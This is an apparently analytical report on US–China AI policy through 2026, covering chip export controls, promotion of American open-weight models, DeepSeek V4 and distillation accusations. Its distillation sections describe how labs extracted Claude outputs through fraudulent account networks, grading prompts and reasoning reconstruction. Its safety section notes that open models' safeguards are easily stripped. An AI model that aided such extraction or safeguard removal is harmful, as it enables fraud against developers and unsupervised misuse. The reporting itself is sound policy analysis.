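Some critics of the controls make the broader argument that chip restrictions provoked China's restrictions on rare earths and sped up its drive for self-sufficiency, a claim the Asia Society reports and disputes. China announced its April 2025 rare earth controls five days before the H20 restriction, so the restriction cannot have provoked them. It may have strengthened the case for self-sufficiency, but Beijing kept pursuing that goal after Washington offered to allow sales of the chip again.

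### DeepSeek, rare earths and lobbying

DeepSeek helps explain the April restriction. R1 drew attention to the value of chips for running models, gave Congress an example to cite, and raised Chinese orders for the H20 to a level that was hard to ignore. The government's stated reason, the risk that the chips would be used in supercomputers, concerned how such orders would be used. However, the export control review began before the selloff, and OpenAI's o1 had already shown in September 2024 that reasoning models need a lot of computing power to run. Officials might have restricted the H20 without R1, though probably later.

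By July, the H20 restriction had become harder to keep because American manufacturers had come to need rare earths from China. Developments at DeepSeek cannot explain the reversal that month. The H20 was as capable as it had been in April, and DeepSeek had since released a stronger model, R1-0528, so Moolenaar's argument applied at least as well as before.

The trade talks explain the timing of the reversal better than lobbying does, since Huang had access to Trump before April and the administration restricted the chip anyway. But the shortage of rare earths does not fully explain why Washington conceded on the H20 rather than on something else. Huang had made that concession easier by arguing that it served American interests, and Sacks repeated the argument. Officials may also have overstated the role of the talks, because a bargain sounded better than giving in to a company.

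The revenue share came too late to have motivated the July decision, but it may explain why Nvidia had to wait until August for its licences.

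## The turn to promoting American open-weight models

Jensen Huang and David Sacks wanted Chinese developers to depend on American chips. The White House applied similar reasoning to models in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. It wanted developers around the world to build on American models, including open-weight models that anyone could download for free. A year earlier, officials had been deciding whether to restrict open-weight models.

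### The debate before DeepSeek

Biden's Order 14110 required the NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications office, to weigh the risks and benefits of publishing powerful models' weights. The office asked for comments in February 2024 and published its report on 30 July. According to Akin Gump's *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the office used a "marginal risk analysis", which looks at the risks specific to open weights instead of the risks of AI as a whole. For example, publishing a model's weights adds little danger if a criminal could get the same help from a closed chatbot.

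NTIA (2024) advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time". It proposed monitoring instead, with officials collecting evidence, setting warning thresholds for particular risks, and restricting access to models if the evidence justified it. The office conceded that its report offered "relatively little insight" into future models, according to Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024).

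The Commerce Department had advised against restricting open weights almost six months before DeepSeek released R1, and Biden's diffusion rule of January 2025 also left developers free to publish them. American open models were therefore not facing a ban, but DeepSeek's success gave officials a new reason to promote them, because Chinese companies might otherwise supply the free models everyone used.

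### Altman's remark and the Action Plan

On 31 January 2025, four days after the fall in Nvidia's shares, a Reddit user asked Sam Altman whether OpenAI would release model weights. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) linked his answer to the DeepSeek shock in its headline. The full reply, which Willison (2025) reproduces, was more guarded. Altman said OpenAI was discussing the idea and that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history", but that some colleagues disagreed and a new strategy was "not our current highest priority".

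The White House took a more definite position in July 2025. America's AI Action Plan, as reproduced by AGORA, states that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research, and that America needs leading open models "founded on American values". The plan leaves the decision to release a model to its developer.

The plan's practical steps were modest, and none of them paid companies to train or release open models. Agencies would help create a market where start-ups and academics could buy computing power for short periods, instead of signing long contracts with cloud companies. They would also expand a pilot programme that gives researchers access to computing, and write a new research strategy. The NTIA, which had weighed restrictions a year earlier, would encourage small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models.

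### OpenAI's gpt-oss models

OpenAI released two open-weight language models, its first since GPT-2, on 5 August 2025, 13 days after the plan. The timing suited the White House, but the plan did not prompt the release. Altman had said in July that the models needed more safety tests, according to heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models*.

The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, is a mixture of experts with 117 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion of them for each token. It fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, while R1 needs a whole server. The smaller gpt-oss-20b runs on a device with 16 gigabytes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) reports that the larger model came close to o4-mini, a reasoning model the company sold, on core reasoning tests. The licence lets anyone modify the models and use them commercially. But OpenAI kept its most valuable technology closed, as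 Goldman points out in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (2025).

OpenAI justified the release in terms much like the plan's. *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) called AI models "a form of soft power" and promised governments an alternative to "autocratic AI", but it did not name DeepSeek or China. Altman's remark in January is better evidence of DeepSeek's influence, since he made it within days of the shock and admitted a mistake. But OpenAI had begun its discussions before he spoke, and it took another six months to release anything.

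### Why it matters whose free models people use

Developers who build a product on a free model learn its quirks, adapt it and write software around it. When many of them choose the same model, they share tools and improvements, which attract more developers. OpenAI compared this to the spread of Linux, the free operating system that runs many of the world's servers. The maker of a widely used model can influence technical standards and, through training, the answers that products built on it give to political questions.

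Open weights also appeal to governments that do not want to depend on a foreign supplier. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) describes Chinese open models as an attractive alternative to a contract with an American company for countries worried about their sovereignty. Munga (2026) writes in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that African developers make a practical choice based on affordability, access and agency. If she is right, an appeal to American values will persuade few of them unless American models are also cheap and easy to adapt.

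The argument is weakest on how long this influence lasts. A company has no hold over people who have downloaded its model, and users of OpenRouter have switched quickly. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that Meta's share of open-model use there fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. A model that the Chinese company Xiaomi released in December 2025 had 27.2% by January 2026. Developers who modify a model appear more loyal, since Meta's Llama kept about a tenth of new adaptations despite few new releases. Chinese companies could therefore lose much of their influence if American companies released better free models, and American companies could lose theirs in the same way.

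### How widely developers use Chinese models

Every available measure showed Chinese models ahead of American ones by early 2026, though the size of the lead varied greatly.

| Measure | Chinese models | American models | Main gap in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of language models from Hugging Face, November 2023 to March 2026 | 1.15 billion | 723 million | includes automated requests |
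| Filtered downloads of all kinds of models created from August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% | credits many adapted copies to whoever adapted them |
| New public adaptations of language models, February 2026 | 70% | about 26% | omits private adaptations |
| Use of leading open models on OpenRouter, January 2026 | 72.7% | 27% at most | covers one service's customers |

#### Downloads

Lambert and Brand counted downloads of about 1,500 language models and found that Chinese models passed American ones in late July 2025, around the time the White House published its plan. This lead is mainly due to Alibaba, whose Qwen family had 942 million downloads, or 82% of the Chinese total. All other Chinese models had about 208 million, less than a third of the American figure. Lambert and Brand date Qwen's rise to the release of Qwen 2.5 in September 2024, before the DeepSeek shock.

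A download in this count is any request for a model's files. Software that fetches a small model every time it runs a test can therefore add thousands of downloads without anyone using the model. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters make up about three-quarters of the total, and Qwen has many of them. A company that downloads a large model once and serves it to millions of people adds only one download.

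In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used a stricter method, counting at most one download of a model per user per day and ignoring models with fewer than 200 downloads. Among models created in the year to August 2025, the Chinese lead was only 1.3 percentage points. Individuals and international groups, many of whom repackage companies' models, accounted for more than half of the downloads. DeepSeek had 9.6% and Qwen 4.6%, the reverse of their order in Lambert and Brand's data. Automated requests for small models and repackaged copies of Qwen probably each explain part of the difference.

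#### Adaptations and use

Adaptations are better evidence that people are building on a model. Lambert and Brand found that the share of new adaptations based on Chinese models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. They relied on labels that developers add when they publish an adapted model on Hugging Face, so their figures exclude unpublished adaptations, such as a version of Qwen that a bank modifies for its own staff.

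OpenRouter measures the tokens that models process, which is closer to actual use. But Lambert and Brand had data only for each month's ten most popular open models. Longpre and colleagues chose not to use OpenRouter because it has a limited set of users and its figures overrepresent models that are hard to buy elsewhere.

#### Start-ups

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in July 2026 that nearly 80% of American start-ups build applications on Chinese models (Cotton, 2026). He cited a report from a congressional commission on China but did not explain how the figure was measured. Interconnects, Nathan Lambert's newsletter, had claimed more narrowly in 2025 that start-ups using open models mostly chose Qwen, while larger companies hesitated. Because many start-ups pay for closed models, a high Chinese share among users of open models would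 be a much lower share of all start-ups.

Individual cases are easier to confirm. Cotton named Airbnb's customer service chatbot, which runs on Qwen, and a coding agent from Cursor built on Moonshot's Kimi. In April 2026 two House committees began investigating Airbnb and Cursor's maker, Anysphere, and in July they wrote to the delivery company DoorDash. The chairmen acknowledged that such companies had sound commercial reasons for choosing these models, including lower cost and more freedom to customise (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks*, 2026).

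#### Where American models did well

To compare models of different sizes and ages, Lambert and Brand divide a model's downloads by those of the tenth most downloaded model in its size class at the same age:

relative adoption = the model's downloads after t days ÷ the tenth-ranked model's downloads after t days

After 180 days, gpt-oss-120b had about 20 times the downloads of the tenth-ranked model, for a score of 20.3. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 11 after 60 days. Both had few popular rivals in their size class, which covers models with 100 to 250 billion parameters.

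CAISI reported in December 2025 that Kimi K2 Thinking had a tenth as many downloads in its first month as R1 and less than a twentieth as many as gpt-oss. By that count, gpt-oss had at least twice as many as R1. This shows that developers would adopt an American open model in large numbers when a leading company offered one. It does not show that they thought gpt-oss was better than R1, because gpt-oss was also far easier to run.

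### Public money and bills

In August 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF) made the largest federal grant for open models. It gave $75 million, and Nvidia gave $77 million, to the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory, to build models for scientists. Ai2 publishes its training data and code as well as its weights. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the partnership "puts the Action Plan to work", according to NSF. But Ai2 had almost certainly applied before the White House published the plan, because NSF announced the award within weeks of the plan and used an existing programme for research infrastructure.

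The $152 million was less than a third of what SemiAnalysis estimated DeepSeek had spent on hardware alone. It could fund useful research models, such as MolmoPoint, which Ai2's *NSF OMAI* lists for March 2026, but not a laboratory on the scale of Alibaba's or OpenAI's.

The National AI Research Resource, the public computing programme, also predates R1. It began as a two-year pilot in January 2024, and the CREATE AI Act would make it permanent. The House Science Committee approved the bill in September 2024 (Axios, 2024), but it did not become law, so the committee had to approve it again in June 2026.

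Congress took up open models in 2026. Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, proposed the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, listed by Legis1 as H.R. 10152. It would have the Commerce Department look for barriers to using American open models and publish comparisons of their cost and performance with those of models from "foreign adversaries". A House subcommittee passed the bill on 1 September, according to Evans's office (*Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026). Evans mentions no money for training models in his summary of the bill. He defines qualified models as those that Americans develop and release, so it is unclear whether an American adaptation of Qwen would count.

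Other officials wanted to restrict Chinese models as well as promote American ones. Cotton proposed barring all federal contractors from using Chinese models, partly to create demand for American alternatives. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), a group of Democratic senators argued that the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable" decisions about access to advanced American models gave companies more reason to adopt Chinese open weights, which American officials cannot switch off.

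On 20 November 2026 two House Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, asked Trump to give American developers of open models access to federal computing and to have agencies use their products. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* also reports that the administration was considering making companies disclose their use of Chinese models. The chairmen were still asking for computing and customers 16 months after the Action Plan, which suggests the government had provided little of either.

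### Private efforts

In August 2025, Nathan Lambert launched the ATOM Project, a campaign for investment in American open models. He was responding to a series of strong models from several Chinese companies that summer, not just to R1. Lambert and Brand, who produced the data, have a cause to promote, but Longpre and colleagues independently found a Chinese lead.

Nvidia became the most successful of the newer American developers. Between August 2025 and March 2026, its models, mainly the Nemotron family, had 30.7 million downloads, compared with 14.8 million for Ai2 and 8.6 million for IBM. Qwen gained more than 600 million downloads from September to March. Nvidia can afford to give models away because it sells the chips people need to run them. In *美国AI“开源”转向*, an essay on American open-source policy, Sun Zhanqing (2026) sees this as a case where a company's interest coincides with national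 strategy.

On 24 July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other companies published a letter urging Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" on downloadable models. Days earlier, reports had said the administration was reviving a plan to ban Chinese models. The signatories also wanted researchers to have easier access to computing, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* points out that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign. OpenAI and Google had released open models but earned their money from closed ones. Three days after the letter, Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM and the Linux Foundation formed an alliance for secure open AI.

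### The safety objection

Nobody can recall downloaded weights, and users can often remove the models' safeguards easily, as Hedlin notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026). He cites an estimate from Britain's AI Security Institute that the best open models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. So developers of closed models have a few months to prepare defences before similar abilities become available without supervision. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open model, had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update.

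Hedlin argues that the United States should make safer open models a national priority, because Chinese ones will circulate whatever American companies do. This applies the NTIA's marginal risk argument to a world with strong Chinese models. A business that switched from DeepSeek to a model that resists hijacking would be better protected, but a criminal could keep using DeepSeek.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to measure how dangerous attackers could make it by modifying it. The company had filtered some material on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons out of the training data. Its researchers then trained versions of the larger model that would not refuse requests and gave them extra material on biology and hacking. These versions did not reach the level that OpenAI defines as "high" capability. Three groups of outside experts reviewed the method. The method is a much stronger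 test than checking whether the original model refuses harmful requests, but it cannot account for better tools that attackers may develop later.

The marginal risk argument also works only if the American model is no more dangerous than what people can already download. In CAISI's tests, gpt-oss solved 49.5% of hacking exercises, compared with 35.5% for R1-0528, DeepSeek's best model when gpt-oss came out. OpenAI had therefore given attackers a more capable free model, even if it stayed below the company's own threshold. The Action Plan's goal of "leading" open models makes this conflict harder to avoid, because a model that leads in general ability will often lead in dangerous abilities too.

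### Who pays for a free model?

In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), Lambert argues that the future of open models depends more on economics than on ability. Training a competitive model is expensive, and any cloud company can sell access to an open one without paying its developer. Closed models also keep gaining abilities that customers will pay extra for, which leaves open models in what Interconnects calls "a state of perpetual catch-up".

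His reply to the sceptics is that companies will increasingly use open models for repetitive work, where a cheap, adequate model is better than a brilliant one. That would create demand but not ensure that the developer gets the revenue. Companies that profit from something else, such as Nvidia from chips or Microsoft and Alibaba from cloud computing, have a better reason to fund open models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a safe harbour for American developers of open weights, which would reduce their legal risk without giving them an income. Public funding could fill the gap, but so far Washington has offered far less than such models cost.

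### Standings in late 2026

Moonshot's Kimi K3 topped the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by people's blind comparisons of their answers, within a day of its release in July 2026. In September Hedlin listed Kimi K3 among the most capable open models, along with GLM 5.3, Qwen3.8 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, all Chinese. In October the three most used models on OpenRouter, open or closed, were Chinese. The main American open models were Nemotron, Meta's Muse Glimmer and Inkling, from the start-up Thinking Machines.

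Open models remained behind the best closed ones, most of which are American. Epoch AI put the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its combined measure of ability. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot train for. It also found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1, which means Washington reacted to DeepSeek when open models were unusually close to the frontier.

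A lag of several months matters less to customers who want a cheap model they can modify. Williams (2026) warned in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American strategy of prioritizing frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper open ones. Chinese models were still the leading open-weight models at the start of December 2026.

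## Distillation charges and the muted reaction to DeepSeek V4, 2026

Chinese developers stayed within months of the American frontier despite having far fewer chips. In 2026 American companies and officials increasingly attributed this to distillation, accusing the Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American ones. The White House formally made the accusation on 23 April 2026, one day before DeepSeek released V4, its first model with a new architecture since R1. V4 did not cause a selloff or a burst of bills.

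### How distillation works

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced distillation in 2015 as a way to make smaller models. A large "teacher" model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and developers train a "student" to reproduce those probabilities. After "The capital of Australia is", for example, the teacher might give "Canberra" 97% and "Sydney" 2%, and the student learns from both numbers. AI companies routinely distill their own models to sell cheaper versions.

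An outsider with a paid account usually sees only the teacher model's text. The outsider sends prompts through the API, the interface that lets software query a model, then saves the answers and trains its own model to make those answers more likely. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) also describes subtler methods. Some users had Claude grade other answers against a checklist, which supplies the scores that reinforcement learning needs. Others gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to write out the reasoning that might have led to it.

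Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so Chinese laboratories bought access from resellers that run networks of fraudulent accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of ordinary customers.

Distillation traffic is hard to distinguish from heavy ordinary use. A prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst looks innocent, and a company testing its own product might send thousands like it. The 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported average about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. Anthropic therefore looked for signs of coordination, such as accounts that shared payment methods, sent synchronized requests and concentrated on the same few abilities.

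### From OpenAI's first charge to Anthropic's count

OpenAI told the Financial Times in late January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, but it published none. Howard Lutnick told senators that DeepSeek had drawn on Meta's open platform, which would not have required fraud. DeepSeek later said that it had trained V3 on material from the web and had not intentionally used text generated by OpenAI's models, according to Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek launches 1.6 trillion parameter V4 on Huawei chips*. That statement does not rule out training on ChatGPT answers that other people had posted online.

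The Select Committee repeated the charge in April 2025, but criticism in Washington cooled for almost a year, according to Asia Times. OpenAI revived the charge in a memo to the committee on 12 February 2026. According to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*, OpenAI had found accounts linked to DeepSeek employees who were using third parties to get around its access limits. Defense One (2026) quotes OpenAI as calling its evidence "indicative of ongoing attempts" to distil American models, a weaker claim than saying the attempts had succeeded.

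Anthropic gave the first detailed figures on 23 February, attributing about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to three Chinese companies.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Share of the total | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | about 1% | reasoning, grading answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | about a fifth | agents, coding, computer vision |
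| MiniMax | over 13 million | nearly four-fifths | coding agents, use of tools |

DeepSeek was by far the smallest of the three. Michael Horowitz, a contributor to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), attributed all 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek, overstating its share about a hundredfold.

If each of DeepSeek's exchanges yielded 2,000 tokens, the total was 300 million tokens, about one fifty-thousandth of the text used to train V3. At Anthropic's price of $25 per million tokens for Opus 4.6, the answers would have cost $7,500. A data set that small cannot give a model its general knowledge, but it can change how the model behaves. A few thousand examples, for instance, made R1's reasoning readable. Anthropic counted only the Claude traffic it had detected, and OpenAI gave no comparable total for its own models.

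Anthropic said it had identified each company with high confidence from network addresses and account data, and had traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. It did not publish the underlying data. It also had a policy interest in the finding. Critics had cited DeepSeek's progress as proof that chip controls were failing, and Anthropic could now reply that the progress depended in significant part on American models. It added that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips, which gave it another argument for controls.

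### The memorandum, the cable and the bill

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, signed memorandum NSTM-4 on 23 April. He accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, but named no company. Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* (2026) lists four government commitments: to tell American companies about the tactics and actors involved, help them coordinate, develop best practices with them, and "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Kratsios announced no penalties, and he conceded that distilled models do not match the full performance of the originals, though they may appear comparable on selected tests.

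The most practical of these promises was to help companies coordinate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information on distillation through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. But they shared little because they were unsure what antitrust law allows competitors to tell each other, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). Its author's organisation had asked the government for guidance, but the memorandum did not settle the question.

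The State Department went further in naming companies. In a cable that Reuters reported on 24 April, it told diplomats to warn foreign governments about distillation by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It also sent Beijing a formal message. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that the White House accusation could complicate Trump's upcoming visit to Beijing. China's Foreign Ministry called the claims groundless and urged Washington to stop trying to contain Chinese technology.

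Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced H.R. 8283 with John Moolenaar on 15 April. The *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give the State Department 180 days to determine which foreign entities had extracted abilities from closed American models. The department would publish their names, and the president could freeze their American assets. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version 43–0 on 22 April.

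The bill defines an extraction attack as unauthorised use of a closed model's outputs to build or improve another model, if the user evades access controls, uses false credentials or breaks terms that forbid such training. Officials could infer the purpose from the volume, timing and coordination of the queries. Because breaking the terms would be enough by itself, the definition could cover a student in London who trained a small model on ChatGPT's answers. The penalties apply only to foreigners, so an American company that did the same would not face them.

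In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Michelle Lopes Maldonado supports the bill but objects to this reliance on private contracts, which companies can change at will. She would require both account fraud and systematic extraction. She also wants the government to publish a summary of its evidence for each name on the list, since it might otherwise rely on accusations from the listed companies' American competitors. Finally, she asks for explicit protection for academic and security research.

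The Entity List provision requires an interagency committee to vote on listing attackers, but the introduced text appears to limit this requirement to attacks after the first 180-day assessment, so the campaigns that Anthropic reported would not trigger a vote. The text also does not require Commerce to publish a listing that the committee approves, and DeepSeek's own listing reportedly stalled at that step.

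### What followed the April measures

The government made more accusations but imposed no reported penalties. *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable* (Johnson, 2026) reports that in July Kratsios accused Moonshot of secretly using Fable to build Kimi K3. In September, three security agencies jointly warned about six Chinese companies. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October, the government had not added any Chinese developer of open-weight models to the Entity List over distillation.

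Members filed the text of H.R. 8283 as a House amendment in June, but supporters, including Hansen (2026) in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, were still asking Congress to pass it in November. A milder bipartisan bill in October would have NIST write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

Putting a company on the Entity List does not necessarily stop it from releasing capable models. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), Z.ai (Zhipu) was already on the list when it released the open-weight model that NIST judged the most capable at hacking so far.

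Companies did more than the government to make distillation harder. In October 2026 Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a technique that had helped them extract reasoning. It also limited suspicious accounts and banned tens of thousands of them. Zhou reports that, by Anthropic's own figures, these steps cut the reasoning outsiders could extract by 90–99% and wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,000 cases. David Sacks suggested such defences might reduce the need for government action.

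### How much of China's progress does distillation explain?

The NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest claim in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They called distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development and said DeepSeek had used it to train V3 and R1. They also called the $5.6 million training cost misleading because it left out the cost of the distilled data.

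The agencies say DeepSeek distilled 12 American models to train V3 and R1, but at least eight of them, including Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, came out after R1, so DeepSeek could have used those only for later updates. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old enough that the agencies may still be right that DeepSeek copied something before January 2025, but most of the listed models cannot explain R1, which caused the DeepSeek shock. Buying a billion tokens of answers costs tens of thousands of dollars, which hardly changes a bill of $5.6 million. The large saving is in research that the American company had already paid for, and nobody has published a sound estimate of it.

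Chinese critics reply that distillation cannot account for DeepSeek's engineering. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) points to DeepSeek's latent attention and mixture-of-experts designs, which no one could learn from Claude's answers. This is a good objection to the claim that distillation explains everything, because DeepSeek's low costs came largely from those designs and R1-Zero learned to reason from problems with checkable answers. But a laboratory with an original architecture can still use distillation in the last stage of training. The Fudan essay also predicts that the American crackdown will cause a shortage of high-quality synthetic data, which would not matter much if Chinese laboratories had little use for it.

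Fudan also accuses the Americans of double standards. Researchers at Stanford and Berkeley built the early open models Alpaca and Vicuna partly from the outputs of OpenAI's models, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. These cases weaken the moral charge of theft, but they don't show how much DeepSeek gained from distillation. Fudan's example of Cursor copying China is less apt, because the American company built its coding model on Kimi weights that Moonshot had published for others to use.

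Just Security, which favours sanctions, concedes that the public record does not show how much any particular laboratory relies on distillation. Some of the most useful evidence came in November 2026, after American companies had strengthened their defences against it. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month but fell behind, partly because of those defences, according to an anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). That suggests distillation was saving Z.ai time, but it was not indispensable, since the company released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that same week and said a new design let the model match others about three times its size.

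### DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026 as two open-weight models. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, more than twice as many as V3, and V4-Flash has 284 billion. V4 can take in a million tokens at once, about as long as several long novels. It does this with a fraction of the computing V3 would need because it uses a new hybrid form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each word to earlier ones. In the final stage of training, V4 generated its own answers and ten teacher models corrected them. This form of distillation needs constant access to the teachers, which a company can arrange much more easily with its own models than with a rival's.

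V4-Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens, about a seventh of the price of Opus 4.6, and V4-Flash cost $0.28. But V4-Pro was more expensive than two Chinese models of similar ability, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Zhipu's GLM 5.1, according to Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations. DeepSeek admitted that it lacked the chips to serve V4-Pro to most customers.

DeepSeek had adapted V4 to run on Huawei's Ascend chips and said the model's price could fall once Huawei made more of them. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek also trained V4 on Ascend chips. McGuire reports that American officials believe DeepSeek used smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from China. DeepSeek's technical paper does not name the training hardware, so neither account is certain. If the officials are right, V4 showed that Chinese customers could use a strong model without Nvidia chips,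 but not that a Chinese laboratory could train one without them.

### How CAISI calculated an eight-month lag

CAISI estimated that V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI (2026) used a method from school testing called item response theory, which treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. The method estimates an ability θ for every model and a difficulty δ for every task, so that the chance of success is

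p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its scale, a model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and 200 extra points of ability roughly triple the odds of success. V4 scored 800, close to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

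| Test | V4-Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Translating programs between languages (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Software problems fixed (SWE-bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
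| **Overall score** | **800** | **999** | **1,260** |

With a 460-point lead over V4, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time.

V4 showed almost no lag in mathematics but a large one in hacking, a difference that a single overall score doesn't show. It beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, yet its overall score was 199 points lower. One hacking test counts as much toward that score as the three mathematics tests together, and CAISI estimated V4's hacking score from only some of the problems. CAISI's margin of error of 28 points either way covers statistical noise but not the choice of weights. At the pace implied by the scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, 28 points corresponds to about two weeks of progress.

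CAISI also gave all the models the same agent software and limited how many tokens they could use, which may have lowered the score of a model that works better with a different setup. Outsiders cannot reproduce the PortBench results because CAISI has not published the benchmark.

DeepSeek estimated its own lag at three to six months. It had chosen the benchmarks in its report, whereas CAISI had fixed its list before seeing the results. V4 did worst on tests that DeepSeek had left out. Private tests also showed a longer lag than public ones for open models in general, so eight months is plausible as an average across CAISI's five fields. CAISI also reported a finding in V4's favor, that it was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. In September 2025, CAISI had reported that DeepSeek's models cost more than a comparable American one.

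### Why V4 did not cause another shock

R1 had surprised investors. By April 2026 they expected Chinese models to be cheap, open and some months behind, and V4 was all three. McGuire described the reaction as muted, and his colleague Jessica Brandt saw V4 as an incremental advance over other Chinese models.

The fear behind the Nvidia selloff, that cheaper models would reduce demand for chips, had also weakened. Nvidia's revenue had kept growing as models got cheaper, and DeepSeek's own chip shortage hardly suggested that AI companies would need fewer chips. V4's support for Huawei chips was a more serious threat to Nvidia, and Jensen Huang had warned that such a step would be a "horrible outcome" for America. But Nvidia had already lost most of its Chinese business, so investors had less to fear from losing the rest.

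Congress was already dealing with China's AI companies when DeepSeek released V4. The Select Committee had held a hearing on them on 16 April, and the House committee had approved H.R. 8283 two days before the release. The White House memorandum came out the day before V4. V4 therefore cannot have prompted any of these steps, although its release so soon afterwards made them look like a response.

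Moonshot's Kimi K3 revived the debate in July. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, wrote that the model had "compressed a year’s worth of unresolved AI policy debate into a single news cycle". Kimi K3 had topped a public leaderboard, while V4 had arrived visibly behind the American models. Washington seems to have reacted to the appearance that China had caught up, regardless of which Chinese company was responsible.

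## From the H200 decision to the defence bill of December 2026

The White House agreed to let Nvidia sell better chips to China before accusing Chinese companies, in 2026, of copying American models. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could ship its H200 to "approved customers" there in return for a 25% cut for the US government, up from the 15% he had sought on the H20. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) reports that Trump had discussed the idea with advisers for weeks and said Xi Jinping had responded favourably. Trump did not approve sales of Nvidia's best chips, Blackwell and the forthcoming Rubin, according to Fortune (2025).

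### How the H200 compares with the H20

The H200 contains the same processor as the H100, with more and faster memory. It performs 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*. That speed gives it 6.7 times the H20's score on BIS's measure of total processing performance. The B200, a Blackwell chip, is 2.27 times as fast as the H200, based on the figures in SemiAnalysis' *B200 vs H200*.

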